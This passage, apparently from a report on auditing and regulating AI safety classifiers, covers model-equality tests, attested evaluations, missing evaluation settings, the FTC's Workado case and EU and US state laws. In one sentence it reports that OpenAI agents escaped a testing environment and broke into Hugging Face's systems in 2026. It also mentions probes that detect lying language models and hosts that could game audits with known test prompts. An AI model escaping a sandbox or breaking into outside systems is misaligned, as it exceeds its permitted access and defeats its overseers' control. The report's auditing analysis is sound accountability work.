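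The second task was to detect cheating, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Networks given only a yes-or-no prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layers raised it by about 0.11 more. A hosted guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives an auditor the same kind of uninformative output.

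However, these were toy classifiers with five input features, and the simulated auditors had no trusted copy to compare with. Anyone with a guard's weights can run the same prompts locally and check whether the verdicts differ.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer gave an AUC of 0.92 with 100 examples, while 3,000 examples without that access gave 0.90. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the training data. An audit method that works on one kind of fault may therefore do poorly on another. Goyal and colleagues tested no guards and did not study access to training records, so the value of the third level in the table remains unmeasured.

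### Which model is running

A hosted model's name is only the host's claim about which model is running. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists other possibilities, including an older version, a cheaper substitute and a compressed copy.

A publisher can hash each file it releases and sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the publisher released exactly those files. For compressed copies, Patodiya cites a study by Liu and Tsai that tests whether a file can be rebuilt bit for bit from the publisher's full-precision version. A match shows that the compressed weights came from that version. Neither method shows which weights a remote server has loaded.

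Hardware attestation can show whether a host is running the published weights. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a key built into the chip. If the measurement covers the weights, a customer can compare it with the published files. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this a promising route to proof, but it works only if hosts adopt it. Hosts could instead supply a cryptographic proof that they ran the right computation, although Cai and colleagues warn of substantial overhead for large models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a proof-based system designed to keep overhead low and the weights confidential.

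Statistical tests don't need the host's cooperation. The best-known one comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*:

1. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects around ten answers to each from both.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. The distance between the two sources is the average match between two reference answers, plus the average match between two of the host's answers, minus twice the average match between one of each.
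4. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two of the host's answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and a host answer match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the host ran the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero.

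In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 hosted versions of Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights.

Guard models are harder to test by sampling because their answers are short and usually near certain. Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 0.9998 for a harmless question about Linux, so an auditor would need thousands of samples to see any other answer. Borderline prompts are more informative, but if the original model answers "unsafe" 50% of the time and an altered copy 60%, the auditor still needs about 385 samples from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on one prompt.

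An auditor can check whether a provider is running the released classifier by comparing its verdicts on a few thousand different prompts with those of a local copy. A few verdicts will differ anyway because the two run on different servers. Comparing token probabilities would be much more efficient, but four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't return any.

Compression is especially difficult to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but the classifiers performed at about chance, with accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%. On smaller models, the equality test detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, and its detection rate was usually close to its 5% false alarm rate. That is much worse than Gao and colleagues' typical result, and it matters here because many guards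 are small. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detection depends on both the model and the prompts. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors need unpublished prompts.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tested a cheaper method of verifying a model's identity, using 165 models. The method prompts a model for things like a random number or a favorite color, because each model has its own answering habits. With the full set of questions, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors (the equal error rate). Bruckner excluded guard models, which would presumably answer such questions with "safe".

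An error rate of 7.3% is acceptable for screening but too high for an accusation. If 100 of 1,000 hosts were cheating, the test would catch about 93 and wrongly flag about 66 honest ones, so roughly four in ten accusations would be false. Passing a test doesn't prove that a host is honest either, because an equality test covers only the samples it compared (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026).

These methods can establish who released a model or whether a host is running it, but not whether the model card's performance claims are true. If Meta had signed the faulty Llama Guard 2 template of April 2024 and a host had served it on attested hardware, the classifier's verdicts would have been just as wrong.

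### Attested evaluations

An attested evaluation links a score to the exact weights, test data and code that produced it. The evaluation harness runs inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a record containing the hashes of all three and the result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) proposes using a cryptographic proof for the same purpose. The computational overhead should be less of an obstacle for a classifier with 22 million parameters than for a large chatbot.

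This would help with private benchmarks. Meta could prove that a particular version of Prompt Guard 2 reached its published recall on a particular test file without releasing the file. Meta couldn't change the test set between versions unnoticed, because the hash would change, and nobody could claim the score for a compressed copy of the model.

But the signed record would not show that the labels are sensible, that the test items resemble real traffic, that the model never saw those items in training, or that the code is correct. An attested run of DonkeyRail's evaluation would have certified its wrong, interpolated rates. Someone still has to inspect the data and the code, which requires the third level of access.

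### Results without settings

Most published evaluations lack even an unsigned record of how the tester ran the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines scores from leaderboards, papers and other sources and shows which details are missing. In June 2026 the system held 101,955 results for 5,816 models.

The system had 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 202 of them lacked the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's answers are, the maximum output length, or both. Only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI, so at least 175 of the incomplete ones came from other organizations. Outside evaluators therefore can't blame OpenAI for most of the incomplete results.

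Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark. On average, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers reported none. These omissions make disagreements hard to resolve. For example, Llama 3.2's score on a general knowledge test is 20.9% in one source and 61.8% in another.

The missing settings affect some guards more than others. Temperature doesn't matter for Prompt Guard 2, which generates no text, but it can change the verdicts of a guard that samples its answer, as NemoGuard did at a temperature of 0.6. A short output limit can cut off the output of a guard that reasons first, before it gives a verdict.

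A result could pass this two-item check and still be impossible to reproduce, because guard scores also depend on other details. A guard's record would also need the items that Mozilla.ai's registry compares, such as the threshold rule and the label mapping, plus the model revision, the exact prompt and how outputs with no readable verdict were handled.

A complete record isn't evidence that the test was good. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as if it measured quality.

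### The Workado case

The closest legal precedent involves a classifier that detects AI-written text. The company Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, challenged that claim in 2025.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it on Hugging Face. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on several kinds of text. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the tests on academic text, although it promoted the detector mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students reported was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of AI-written samples.

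The original documentation was accurate, and the mismatch arose when a company applied one of the documented figures to a different use. A business selling a chatbot filter built on Llama Guard could make the same mistake by advertising a score measured on unrelated content.

The case also shows how easily people confuse accuracy with recall. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC reported that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, but the complaint gives 53% as its recall on AI-written text. If the students' two figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI samples, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing.

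The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The second ground would make a case against the seller of a safety classifier much easier to bring, because a regulator would only have to show that the seller had no good basis for the advertised recall, without establishing the classifier's true recall.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence. It also has to keep the records behind any such claim, including:

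- the test protocol and the reasons for the chosen metrics
- the test data, its sources and the share of each class
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suits the expected use
- the statistical analysis, including counts of each kind of error

These are close to the records that an auditor would need to explain why a guard's published score differs from an outside one, but the order requires Workado only to keep them, not to publish them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also asked for independent testing.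 The FTC declined, saying that the order already dealt with the alleged conduct.

The case has limits as a precedent. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on the evidence, and the order binds only Workado. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell, notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. It is also unclear whether the FTC would treat the model card of a free download as advertising. But the agency still pursues companies that sell AI products on false claims. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "AI-powered" marketing service.

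### The EU and state laws

The general ban on deceptive claims probably applies to guard models more directly than the new AI laws do. The EU's AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Ordinary chatbot moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Since August 2025, the Act has also required publishers of general-purpose models to document their testing. A model that only labels text is probably not general-purpose, and the Act exempts open-source models from this duty unless they pose a systemic risk. If a company builds a guard into a high-risk product, its suppliers have to give the company technical information, but the Act exempts suppliers that release their components under an open-source license. The company would remain responsible for the accuracy of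 the whole product, so it would have to test the guard itself.

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than a small guard model needs. Its incident reporting requirements are also too narrow to cover a wrong label mapping. Goyal and colleagues note that even when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the incident did not trigger a mandatory report.

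SB 53 could still apply to some claims about classifiers, because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that said a filter blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, knowing that the real figure was 60%, might well violate the law. The same exaggeration about a stand-alone profanity filter would not violate it.

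New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to large frontier developers, and both take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes duties to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that the Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits could examine a classifier if the developer's safety framework relies on it. Neither law appears to cover a small publisher that releases only a safety classifier.

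Model cards, signed files, attested evaluations and Evaluation Cards are voluntary for most guard publishers. Low scores in studies of documentation don't show that anyone broke the law. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), for instance, scored 50 models partly on criteria from Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which sets out the documentation required only for high-risk systems.

### Whether to require verification

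Supporters of mandatory verification can point out that people rarely check published scores. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Mamirov and colleagues argue that publishers face little accountability for incomplete documentation because users and regulators have no practical way to assess it. A required test with a fixed threshold rule would also let buyers compare safety classifiers directly, which they can't do when each publisher reports a different measure on its own data.

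The main objection is cost, especially for small publishers. Mamirov and colleagues describe thorough documentation as work for dedicated teams. In their scoring, several large companies reached about 80%, while smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%. Human labels cost much more than computing. For a guard with 14 categories, such as Iris Content Guard, measuring a recall near 90% to within 3 percentage points in each category would take about 5,400 harmful examples, and more for each additional language.

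Another objection is that publishers might disclose less if the law required them to pay for independent confirmation of every figure. The Norwegian students published the weak results that later became the FTC's evidence against Workado. Under such a law, they might have published only the academic result, or no model at all. This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. Mamirov and colleagues measured how much providers disclose, but did not measure how a mandate changes disclosure.

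A rule requiring verification from companies that sell or advertise a filter would have covered Workado but not the students. Those who publish filters for free could have lighter duties, such as stating the revision and threshold and supplying an example with its expected output. Hosting platforms could run that example automatically whenever the files or the library changed. This would have caught the faulty Llama Guard 2 example and ShieldGemma 2's broken import without requiring anyone to judge the models' overall performance.

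Such light duties would not verify scores on private benchmarks, where outsiders most need help. But the cost objection is much weaker for companies like Meta and Google, which have already built and labeled their tests. Letting an independent auditor inspect and rerun a test would presumably cost far less than creating it did.
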